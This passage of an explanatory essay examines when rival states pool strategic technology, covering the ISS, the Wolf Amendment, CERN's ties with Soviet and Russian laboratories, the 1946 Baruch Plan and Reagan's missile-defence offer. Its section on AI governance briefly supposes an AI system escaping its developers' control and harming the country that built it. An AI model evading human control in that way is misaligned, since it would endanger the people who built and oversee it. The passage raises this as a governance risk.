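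Such a departure would be dangerous because drag from the thin upper atmosphere slowly lowers the station's orbit. Russian thrusters, on the Zvezda module and on visiting Progress cargo ships, have provided most of the boosts that raise it again. American gyroscopes normally keep the station at the right angle without using fuel, but they gradually reach the limit of the momentum they can absorb, and Russian thrusters are then used to unload it. American solar arrays supply most of the electricity, including some that the Russian modules use. At least one American and one Russian must always be on board to operate the two segments, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026).

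Roach attributes the partnership's survival to this dependence and to the cost of breaking it up. The crises of 2014 and 2022 largely support his explanation. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of Roscosmos, Russia's space agency, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. That July, his successor said Russia would leave after 2024, but in the same month NASA and Roscosmos agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that each segment would still have an operator if one side's spacecraft were grounded.

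Projects without such mutual dependence fared worse. The European Space Agency dropped Russia from its ExoMars rover mission in 2022, and CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia in 2024. The Moscow Times (2025) notes that many Western countries cut their space partnerships with Roscosmos under sanctions. Neither goodwill among scientists nor low strategic value explains the difference, since these projects had plenty of goodwill and a Mars rover has no more military use than a space station.

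The United States and Russia have since become less equally dependent on each other, as the United States has stayed in the partnership while paying to reduce its reliance on Russia. An American Cygnus cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022, and a SpaceX Dragon did so in 2024. That year NASA also hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will bring the station down at the end of its life, a job that earlier plans had given to Russian cargo ships.

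A leak in the Russian module Zvezda shows a limit of cooperation, because Russia decides how to repair a fault that could endanger the Americans on board. NASA (2026) reports that small cracks have let air escape from the module's transfer tunnel since 2019. In June 2026 the leak led five of the seven crew members to shelter in a Crew Dragon while the other two prepared for extensive repairs. Roscosmos chose to apply more sealant instead. It said there was no threat to the crew, according to Axios' *Why the International Space Station keeps leaking* (2026), but the two agencies still disagree about how serious the problem is.

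### The station in late 2026

Despite the leak, Roscosmos agreed in July 2026 to operate the station through 2030 instead of 2028. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, attended a Soyuz launch at Baikonur that month. Behind the Black's *Russia agrees to extend ISS partnership through 2030* quotes the head of Roscosmos as saying that they had agreed "in principle" but that it was too early to name a date for a formal agreement. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026), the office of a Russian deputy prime minister said that the two countries had a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030.

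Daily operations remain closely integrated. NASA's *Expedition 75 Welcomes Crew-13 and Preps for Crew-12 Departure* (2026) records that the cosmonaut Pyotr Dubrov took command of the station from the American astronaut Jessica Meir on 4 October. Seven people were living on board in early December, according to NASA's *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station* (2026).

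The United States may keep the station longer. Tribou reported in *Congress' updated NASA directive seeks to extend space station life to 2032* that a Senate committee had approved a bill with that aim. But neither the United States nor Russia plans a joint successor. NASA asked companies for proposals for commercial stations in October 2026, according to KWBU's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026), and Russia plans a station of its own. Isaacman and his hosts discussed common technical standards for future stations, however, which would preserve something like the 1975 arrangement of compatible equipment on separate craft.

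### China and the Wolf Amendment

China expressed interest in joining the ISS in 2007. The European Space Agency was open to the idea, and in 2009 Barack Obama and Hu Jintao called for talks on human spaceflight, but the United States never supported Chinese membership. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the subcommittee that funded NASA, added a provision to a spending law barring the agency from using its money for bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress has repeated the provision in later spending laws.

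The Wolf Amendment does not cover multilateral activities, so it does not in itself exclude China from the ISS. Later versions also allow NASA to work with China if it first certifies to Congress that the activity carries no risk of transferring technology important to national or economic security, and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA used this exception in 2023 to let researchers it funds apply for Moon samples that a Chinese probe had brought back. The 1998 agreement is a further barrier, because all the partners must consent before an outside country can use one of the station's laboratories.

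Wolf objected to China's treatment of religious minorities and to its military's role in the space programme. Fear of technology transfer went back to the 1990s, when two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches. American investigators concluded that the advice could help China make its missiles more reliable, and Congress responded in 1998 by putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons.

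These fears do not explain why the United States treated China so differently from Russia, whose space industry was just as close to its missile forces. One difference is that Russia in 1993 already knew how to run a station, so it had much to teach NASA and little to learn, and its power was shrinking. China in 2011 had flown only three crewed missions, and its power was growing. A government worried about relative gains would accept Russia as a partner and refuse China, even though both wanted to work on the same kind of station. The American decision to build ITER with China complicates that explanation, but ITER was multilateral, China paid an equal share, and no partner had a working reactor to copy.

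Domestic politics offers another explanation. The amendment began with one determined committee chairman, and Congress can easily repeat it each year. Both explanations are probably partly right. Regardless, the case weakens the converse of the claim, that rivals readily pool technologies of low strategic value.

China built its own station despite being excluded. It had planned one since 1992 and approved the current design in 2010, the year before the amendment. Russia had sold it Soyuz technology in the 1990s, and the docking mechanism on Chinese spacecraft closely resembles the Russian one that grew out of Apollo-Soyuz. China launched the first module of its Tiangong station in 2021 and completed the basic three-module layout in 2022. It has since offered to host foreign experiments and astronauts. American politicians now speak of crewed spaceflight mainly as a contest with China. The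 Senate Commerce Committee, summarising its 2026 bill, said a permanent Moon base would let the United States "get there before the Chinese".

### Launchers, missiles and the RD-180

Apollo-Soyuz and the ISS can look like counterexamples to the claim that rivals pool only technologies of low strategic value, because rockets can also serve as missiles. The objection holds for launchers, since engines, guidance systems and the skill of building large rockets all transfer to missiles, which is why the United States fought the Indian deal. Cryogenic engines were an arguable case. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so a missile that uses it cannot stay fuelled for long, but the same engineers might have gone on to build something better suited to missiles.

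The partners pooled the habitat, meaning the modules, life support, power and docking ports, but not their launchers, which are far more useful to a military. Astronauts can ride on a Soyuz without learning how to make its engines. Under the 1998 agreement, each partner reaches the station with its own vehicles, and any partner that carries cargo for others must keep marked data and goods confidential.

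Both governments had once seen military uses for crewed stations. The United States worked on a crewed spy station until 1969, when it cancelled the project as automatic satellites improved. The Soviet Union flew armed military stations under the Salyut name, and one of them fired a cannon in orbit in January 1975, six months before the Apollo-Soyuz docking. The Soviets did not open those stations to the Americans, and by 1993 both sides had given up on military crews in orbit. The habitat they pooled had low strategic value, judged by what people expected when they made the agreements. Docking is a partial exception, since the ability to approach another spacecraft can also help a country inspect or attack satellites. However, both countries already had that ability before they began working together.

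The most strategic space technology to pass between Russia and the United States was the RD-180 engine, which Russia's Energomash company developed for American Atlas rockets. Very hot, oxygen-rich gas drove its pumps, a design American engineers had long considered impractical. In 1997 the American buyers ordered 101 engines for about $1 billion, and Atlas rockets used them to launch military and spy satellites. This was a sale rather than pooling, because one side designed and made the engines and the other paid for them. The companies originally planned to make the engine in the United States under licence, which would have transferred the manufacturing know-how, but they never did.

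The engine trade shows that a former enemy in need of money may sell something its old rival will use for defence. In 2014 Russia threatened to stop supplying engines for military launches, and Congress restricted their use and paid for an American replacement. Russia ended supply and technical support in March 2022, after the American company had received all the engines it needed. Both sides could do without the trade, which ended while American and Russian crews continued to share the station.

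## Particle physics at CERN, Dubna and Serpukhov

Particle physicists study the smallest constituents of matter by accelerating particles such as protons and smashing them into targets or each other. The accelerators are huge and expensive, but the discoveries have few direct military or commercial uses, so rivals should find this field among the easiest to share. The Soviet Union never joined CERN, although CERN has become a popular example of science uniting enemies during the Cold War. A group of mostly Western European states founded CERN in 1954, and the Soviet bloc founded its own laboratory two years later at Dubna, north of Moscow. The two sides then cooperated through narrower agreements.

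### Why CERN had no reactor

Support for a shared European laboratory grew after June 1950, when the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional research centres at a UNESCO meeting in Florence. Krige (2004), in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, argued that the proposal served American foreign policy as well as European science. The United States wanted to revive West Germany's economy and science within European institutions that would restrain it, also an aim of the Marshall Plan. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and American physicists were returning to weapons work, so it suited the United States for Europeans to do more of the basic research. American visitors to the laboratory could also find out informally how good Soviet and other foreign scientists were.

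Rabi insisted that the laboratory should have accelerators but no nuclear reactor. He expected a reactor to set the members against each other, because each would put its own atomic power programme and ties with Washington first. Krige (2005) added in *CERN's Early History Revisited*, a later reply to critics, that French officials were promoting a reactor and that it would have kept West Germany out.

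One of those critics, the former CERN head Herwig Schopper, wrote in *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005) that Rabi had essentially summarised earlier European efforts. This weakens Rabi's claim to be the laboratory's father, but it does not refute Krige's main point, since the State Department could have had its own reasons for supporting an idea that Europeans had thought of first.

Krige's argument weakens the claim that particle physics naturally has low strategic value. In the late 1940s physicists had not yet separated it from the rest of nuclear research, which involved reactors, bombs and state secrets. CERN's founders kept its strategic value low by leaving out certain equipment. American officials also expected some practical benefit from basic research. Alan Waterman, the first director of the National Science Foundation, said in 1952 that radar, the atomic bomb, jet aircraft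 and penicillin had all depended on discoveries made abroad.

But the political benefits Krige describes came from having a joint European institution, and would have been much the same if its physicists had discovered nothing. They are not evidence that anyone expected accelerators to change the balance of power. CERN's founding is also not a direct test of whether rivals share strategic technology, because its members were mainly allies and former enemies.

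### How openness deals with relative gains

The second article of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires CERN to have "no concern with work for military requirements" and its results to be "published or otherwise made generally available".

Because CERN must publish its results, members have little reason to worry that a rival will gain more from them than they do. A rival shut out of CERN can still read the findings, unlike one shut out of a secret project, and a rival let in gets no discovery that others lack. The Convention also allows members to withhold any information they think would harm their security if disclosed, so they need to contribute only what they are willing to make public.

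Countries can gain unequally from joint research even when the results are published. People who build and run an accelerator learn skills they could not get from a paper, and the companies that supply it gain experience. A country with stronger industry may also make better use of the same published result. These unequal gains caused most of the difficulty when the two blocs began to work together.

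### The Soviet bloc's own laboratory

At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, the Soviet delegation informally proposed that the Soviet Union join CERN, but CERN's scientists refused. Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, in *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World*, attribute the refusal to CERN's decision to admit no new members for at least two years. But physicists from France and Yugoslavia, both CERN members, had encouraged Poland to consider joining, and Soviet officials suspected an attempt to divide their bloc.

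That November Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet ministry responsible for atomic weapons and energy, proposed an eastern laboratory instead. He argued that the United States had orchestrated the creation of CERN and would use its results. He also doubted that helping to fund CERN would guarantee communist countries access to it in a crisis. On 26 March 1956 eleven communist states, including China, founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) on a previously secret site at Dubna.

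Vannikov had always intended the new institute to exchange data and staff with CERN. The staff exchange began in 1960, when three physicists from Dubna went to Geneva for six months, and two from CERN later went to Dubna. This was a minimal form of pooling, in which each side kept its own machines.

### The Serpukhov agreement

Cooperation deepened when the Soviet Union had a more powerful accelerator than any in the West. On 14 October 1967 the new machine, near Serpukhov, south of Moscow, reached a record energy of 76 billion electronvolts (GeV). CERN's largest accelerator reached 28 GeV, and no Western machine overtook the Soviet one until 1972.

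CERN had signed an agreement with the Soviet atomic energy committee that July. It promised the Soviets a fast ejection system, which throws protons out of the accelerator's ring in a short burst, and a radio-frequency separator, which picks out one kind of particle from the mixture that the protons create when they hit a target. The Soviets lacked both. In return, CERN's physicists could experiment with the world's most energetic beam. France made a similar bargain in 1966. It supplied Mirabelle, a large tank of liquid hydrogen in which passing particles left trails of bubbles. CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003) records that the tank yielded more than three million photographs.

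The two sides also shared know-how. Mixed teams built and tested the separator, and CERN's director-general, Bernard Gregory, argued that Soviet physicists had to work in Geneva to learn how to operate it. *The High Energy Separated Beam and the RF-Separator for IHEP (Serpukhov)*, by Galjaev, Kotov and colleagues, set out the design and has four authors from each laboratory. The Soviet Union and an organisation whose members mostly belonged to NATO were thus designing equipment together, which is the deepest level of pooling. But their joint design covered only this instrument, and the Soviet Union had already designed the accelerator on its own.

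Western export controls still applied to the equipment. CERN and Swiss officials sorted it by country of origin and asked each government for permission to send it. The European governments agreed, but the United States blocked a laser and some similar items, so the staff at Serpukhov had to find substitutes. American officials evidently thought that an instrument could be strategic even if the physics was not. They could withhold the laser without stopping the project because it was separable from the rest of the equipment.

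The joint work soon produced a discovery that neither bloc could have used against the other. A team from CERN and Serpukhov measured how likely different particles were to interact with protons at increasing energies. For one type, the positive kaon, the likelihood rose by a few per cent. Physicists called this the Serpukhov effect, and experiments at CERN and at Fermilab, near Chicago, later found the same rise for every particle in the family that includes protons and kaons.

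The two superpowers were slower to cooperate with each other. Hof and colleagues describe how each insisted on exchanging equivalent specialists, resources and information. In November 1970, they agreed that each would send seven scientists and some equipment to the other's laboratory, the Soviet Union to what became Fermilab and the United States to Serpukhov. The strict matching suggests that both governments worried about relative gains in access and training, even though they planned to publish the results jointly.

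Physicists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe also hoped to build a "world accelerator". Forty-five of them discussed it near Geneva in 1971, and in 1974 Fermilab's director, Robert Wilson, proposed merging CERN, Serpukhov and his own laboratory under one council. Governments never agreed to either idea. They went further with the joint fusion reactor design of the 1980s, although fusion promised far greater economic gains. Low strategic value alone was therefore not enough to produce deep pooling. Each bloc could build a leading accelerator on its own, and each wanted the prestige of having the best one.

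That competition changed the terms of the exchange. By 1975 Fermilab had overtaken Serpukhov, and CERN was building a 300 GeV accelerator that Soviet physicists wanted to use. CERN, which had made economic concessions to get into Serpukhov in 1967, now asked the Soviet side to help pay for access to the new machine. A protocol signed in July 1975 let Soviet teams in.

### The break with Russia and Belarus

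Cooperation survived the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, two months after CERN had packed equipment for Serpukhov. Russian institutes later helped to build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, and its detectors, but the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended the cooperation.

The CERN Council, in which the member governments vote, suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022 and barred new collaborations with Russia. Later that month it cancelled joint events and stopped accepting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the cooperation agreements expire, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and on 30 November 2024 for Russia. According to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), Russians who already held passes could keep working at CERN until 30 November. CERN (2023) said that Russian and Belarusian citizens could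 continue if they had a post at an institution elsewhere.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia, including several hundred from Dubna, worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). In September 2024 the newspaper Dawn reported that the end of the collaboration would affect fewer than 500 people linked to Russian institutes, and that about 15 Belarusians had reportedly lost access already. blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) put the Russian figure at under 350 on the eve of the deadline, most of whom did not live in Geneva. About 90 scientists had found posts in Europe or the United States that allowed them to stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year so that they could finish their theses.

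CERN could replace Russia's contributions at a modest cost relative to its annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs. Its director for research, Joachim Mnich, told Physics Today that the laboratory and its partners would have to find 2.3 million francs a year to run the experiments. They also had to cover, over several years, 50 million francs' worth of parts that Russia had promised for upgrades. Russian teams spent the years before the deadline handing over their tasks. Mnich thought that in most cases other institutes had learned what they needed, though he accepted that some research might suffer.

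CERN could replace what Russia contributed, so Russia was much easier to expel from CERN than from the space station, where neither side could keep its half running alone. This also helps explain why CERN kept working with the Soviet Union in 1968, when its physicists had no other way to work at Serpukhov's energies. Russia's war in Ukraine has also been far bloodier than the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Ukraine is an associate member of CERN. The break was legally simple too, because CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus ran for five years and renewed automatically unless one side gave notice, whereas ITER has no procedure for removing a member.

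Low strategic value did not protect the partnership, and may even have made ending it more attractive. A government can cut off a physics collaboration in protest without weakening its own defence or economy. Russian officials played down the loss. Mikhail Kovalchuk, president of the Kurchatov Institute, called the specialists' return a "gift" to Russia. T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024) quoted a physicist at Dubna who said that nobody took Kovalchuk seriously and that dozens of colleagues had left for Germany and the United States.

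### Dubna's separate treatment

CERN did not end its cooperation with Dubna. JINR is legally an international organisation with its own agreement, which was due to expire in January 2025. Ending it required a two-thirds majority. T-invariant reported that a vote in March 2024 fell short and that Germany's abstention was decisive. A second vote in June also failed. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion. The agreement now runs until January 2030, but the 2022 restrictions still apply. Scientists already involved can continue existing work, but the two laboratories cannot start new joint projects.

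Dubna's international character is debatable. Even the Council's resolution on the institute (CERN, 2022) acknowledged that it had close ties to the Russian government, which provided most of its funding. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on one of CERN's main experiments, found in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (2026) that Russia paid over 80% of the institute's budget in 2023 and that 93% of the staff were Russian citizens. In late November 2025, CERN's database still listed 244 Dubna researchers and family members with access to its sites, and another 80 people with access to its computing systems.

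Hryn'ova also disputes that the cooperation is harmless. The town of Dubna has a drone factory and is home to Raduga, which designs cruise missiles that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. She argues that JINR trains specialists for such companies and shares projects with them, including work on drone engines with the conglomerate AFK Sistema. Ukraine imposed sanctions on the institute in August 2025. A CERN spokesman told Swissinfo that the laboratory did only peaceful research and that its relations with Dubna were now symbolic.

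Hryn'ova, who campaigns for JINR's exclusion, shows that the institute has close ties to arms makers, but she does not trace any particular weapon to work at CERN. Her evidence also points to a weakness in the Convention's answer to relative gains. Publishing every result gives all countries the same physics, but only participating countries gain the practical experience in electronics, computing and engineering. If that experience reaches Raduga or the drone factory, the cooperation has some strategic value, though probably much less than a joint weapons project would have.

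Dubna's role at CERN will probably shrink as current projects end. Mironov (2026) reported in *ЦЕРН сообщил о завершении научных работ на Большом адронном коллайдере* that the Large Hadron Collider stopped work in June 2026 for a four-year rebuild. JINR has been looking for partners elsewhere, and Brazil, China and India have recently signed up. In March 2026 its member governments set up a working group to revise its charter, according to JINR (2026).

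## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Soviet Union would have been a member. Neither side expected to lose much by sharing work on fusion, space stations or particle physics, but both thought atomic technology decisive. The United States offered to share it because of what it could do in war.

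The United States and the Soviet Union had fought Germany together until 1945, but by 1946 each was already preparing for conflict with the other. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes an American war plan from January 1946 that assumed 196 atomic bombs, when the United States had about seven.

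### Why inspection would not be enough

The proposal began with a committee that the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up in January 1946 under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of a public power agency. Their main technical expert was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and the other three were company executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), now usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, began by explaining why the obvious solution would fail.

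That solution was for every country to promise not to make bombs and to let inspectors check. The consultants started with this idea but unanimously gave it up. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards nuclear power, so inspectors would often have to judge what a country intended to do with a plant, rather than whether it should have the plant at all.

Inspection would also take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant of one type used to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion. The inspectors would have to check on the staff as well as the instruments. They would also fall behind the science, and they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Good scientists would not want the job, and foreigners questioning workers would cause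 resentment everywhere, including in the United States. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed international ownership instead. If only an international authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. Inspectors would still be necessary, but they would be looking for unlawful activities, which is much easier than detecting the misuse of lawful ones.

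### Dangerous and safe activities

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and making a weapon from the result. They proposed giving these activities to a new Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations and leaving the rest to countries and companies, under licence.

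| Reserved for the Authority | Open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, less strictly, thorium | Radioactive tracers for medicine and research |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Power reactors using "denatured" fuel, with some supervision |
| Research on atomic explosives | Other atomic research |

Denaturing meant mixing another isotope (a variant of the same element) into the fuel so that it would still produce power but could not readily explode. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process, but thought making a few bombs from one power reactor's fuel might take two or three years. Critics soon questioned how much protection this gave. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, gathered a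 group of its leading scientists within two weeks of publication to study the matter. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea a speculative technical fix that later experience has not supported. It was more mistaken for plutonium than for uranium, since diluted uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again.

The plan's other technical premise was stronger. The consultants argued that no country could make a bomb without uranium, and that rich deposits were few enough to control. They doubted that anyone would soon reproduce the Sun's fusion reactions, yet the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so controlling uranium would have covered it too.

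The Authority would have pooled atomic technology more deeply than ITER or the space station pooled theirs. Its international staff would have designed and run plants together and studied explosives, because the consultants thought the Authority had to lead the field to recognise new dangers. The consultants also tried to limit relative gains by spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil. The drawback was that the Authority would have to build such plants in countries that did not yet have them.

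The United States would hand over its knowledge and factories in stages. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. The consultants accepted, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that any plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, but they thought the monopoly would end anyway. Neither they nor the committee said when the United States should stop making bombs.

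### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces in full. He kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous activities but made three important changes.

Baruch's best-known demands concerned punishment. He wanted the treaty to set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and to stop the Security Council's five permanent members from using their vetoes to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the punishment might have included atomic attack.

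Baruch also reduced the Authority's control over raw materials. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do all the mining and refining. Baruch let the form of control vary and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, left much of the work to private industry.

His third change set the order of steps, which the consultants had left open. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place, but the Authority would survey the world's uranium as one of its first tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Soviet Union would reveal its deposits early, while the United States could still withdraw and keep its bombs. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made much the same criticism at the time, saying that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and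 of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

Baruch was only partly to blame for this, because Acheson's committee had already suggested starting with raw materials and leaving explosives until last. Any plan that removed the bombs at the end would have required the Soviet Union to trust the United States in the meantime.

### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

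Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. His draft convention would have banned atomic weapons at once and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months after it took effect. Each country would have punished violators under its own laws. Two committees would have exchanged scientific information and overseen compliance, under a Security Council in which the Soviet Union kept its veto. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so it would have lost its advantage before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Countries would also have pooled very little under Gromyko's plan, since they would have shared scientific information but no plants.

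In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet position softened that autumn, according to the historian David Holloway, who describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the end of the year Gromyko had also accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote.

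Baruch did not try to find out how much this concession was worth. He presented his final recommendations on 5 December and pressed for a decision before the end of the month. The Commission voted on 30 December. Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that ten members voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote only sent the plan on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

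Gromyko attacked the plan in the UN Security Council in February 1947. The Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records his complaint that it was one-sided and sought an atomic monopoly for one country. He argued that a ban on atomic weapons should not have to wait for a detailed control system, which would take time to work out even if talks went well. The talks continued without result, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

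### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered.

Holloway emphasises Stalin's determination to have a bomb. He argues that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely because they wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, not necessarily because they thought agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Though late, this recollection is consistent with Stalin having begun the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. The programme alone does not prove that Stalin would have refused every deal, because a government can build a weapon while negotiating to abolish it, as the United States was doing.

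American unwillingness to give up the bomb is at least as well documented. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall plan. With the army shrinking quickly, they saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Groves was also secretly trying to corner the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that his effort controlled 97% of output. American caution extended to allies too. In August 1946 Congress stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with Britain, its partner in the wartime project.

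The historian Shane Maddock, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, argues that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe instead suggest that Baruch acted from a mixture of vanity, caution about American security and concern for private business. If Maddock is right, the United States never seriously offered to pool the bomb, and the Soviet refusal is weaker evidence about whether rivals will pool strategically valuable technology. His view is hard to apply to Lilienthal's consultants, who seem to have believed in their plan. But they did not conduct the negotiations, and Zaidi and Dafoe also think that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

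The Soviet government also had good reasons to fear the plan itself. Inspectors who mapped its mines and factories would have given American bombers a list of targets. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a general problem of arms control, since inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. The Soviet Union also did not expect the Authority to treat it fairly. Skobeltsyn thought it would probably be American in practice, and the vote of ten to none suggests why. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty.

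Poor bargaining made matters worse but probably did not decide the outcome. Baruch spent much of his effort demanding that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. A more flexible negotiator could have dropped the demand, but the two sides would still have disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

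Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan. They mention more drastic changes that might have saved it, including Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculated that Stalin's successors might then have been more accommodating. They might have accepted a junior place in the world, but they would still have had to open their country to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs.

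### Fear of the weapon and fear of the rival

Both governments knew how powerful the bomb was. The United States had destroyed two cities with it, and the Soviet Union, though devastated by the war, was devoting scarce resources to building one. But each feared the other's advantage more than the weapon itself, so knowing its power did not push them towards pooling. A government that feared a rival's bomb could protect itself by having its own, so the weapon's power was also a reason to want it.

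Neither government was much afraid of an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Stalin did not seem to fear one and thought he could catch up, or make up the difference with conventional forces. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. Groves usually predicted that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years, but it took four. The scientists who supported international control most strongly generally expected the monopoly to be short, so by their estimate the United States would give up less by sharing. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised that other countries could catch up within four years and recommended sharing scientific information through an international body.

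The plan's failure does not contradict the strong form of the claim, and it narrows the weak form. The plan failed even though the danger was plain and the United States had made a formal offer, so fear of a technology is not enough on its own to make rivals pool it. The United States and the Soviet Union later shared some nuclear safety technology, but each kept its own weapons.

### How far the case applies to AI

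The plan is now often cited in debates about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea of international control, while Boudreaux and colleagues take the plan as a warning that a rival will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

That warning applies most strongly when one country is far ahead. In 1946 only one side had the bomb, so whoever moved first would take most of the risk. Two countries with similar AI systems could give up similar things at the same time. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the conditions that might have made a nuclear bargain easier. But even a small lead could revive the dispute over who should move first if the country ahead expected its lead to grow.

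Other differences make AI harder to put under common ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies do most AI development, that knowledge of AI is widespread, and that nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI development. They also note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops bringing an advantage.

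The danger is also different. The main fear in 1946 was that people would use the bomb on purpose, and a government could believe that its own bombs were safe. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the country that built it, so building it first would offer less protection. This would make a shared arrangement more attractive only if leaders distrusted their own systems as well as their rival's. A government confident that its engineers could keep control would still have the same reason to build its own that Truman and Stalin had.

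## Reagan's offer to share missile defence

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored ways to destroy ballistic missiles in flight with lasers, particle beams or small interceptors, some of them in orbit. According to a historical introduction to Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983), the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system.

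Reagan offered to share the results of American missile defence research with the Soviet Union. Nobody had yet built the defence he was offering, unlike the atomic bomb, which the United States already had when it proposed the Baruch Plan.

### Why a shield threatens the other side

Each superpower discouraged attack by keeping enough missiles to strike back. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 protected this arrangement by limiting each side to a small ground-based missile defence.

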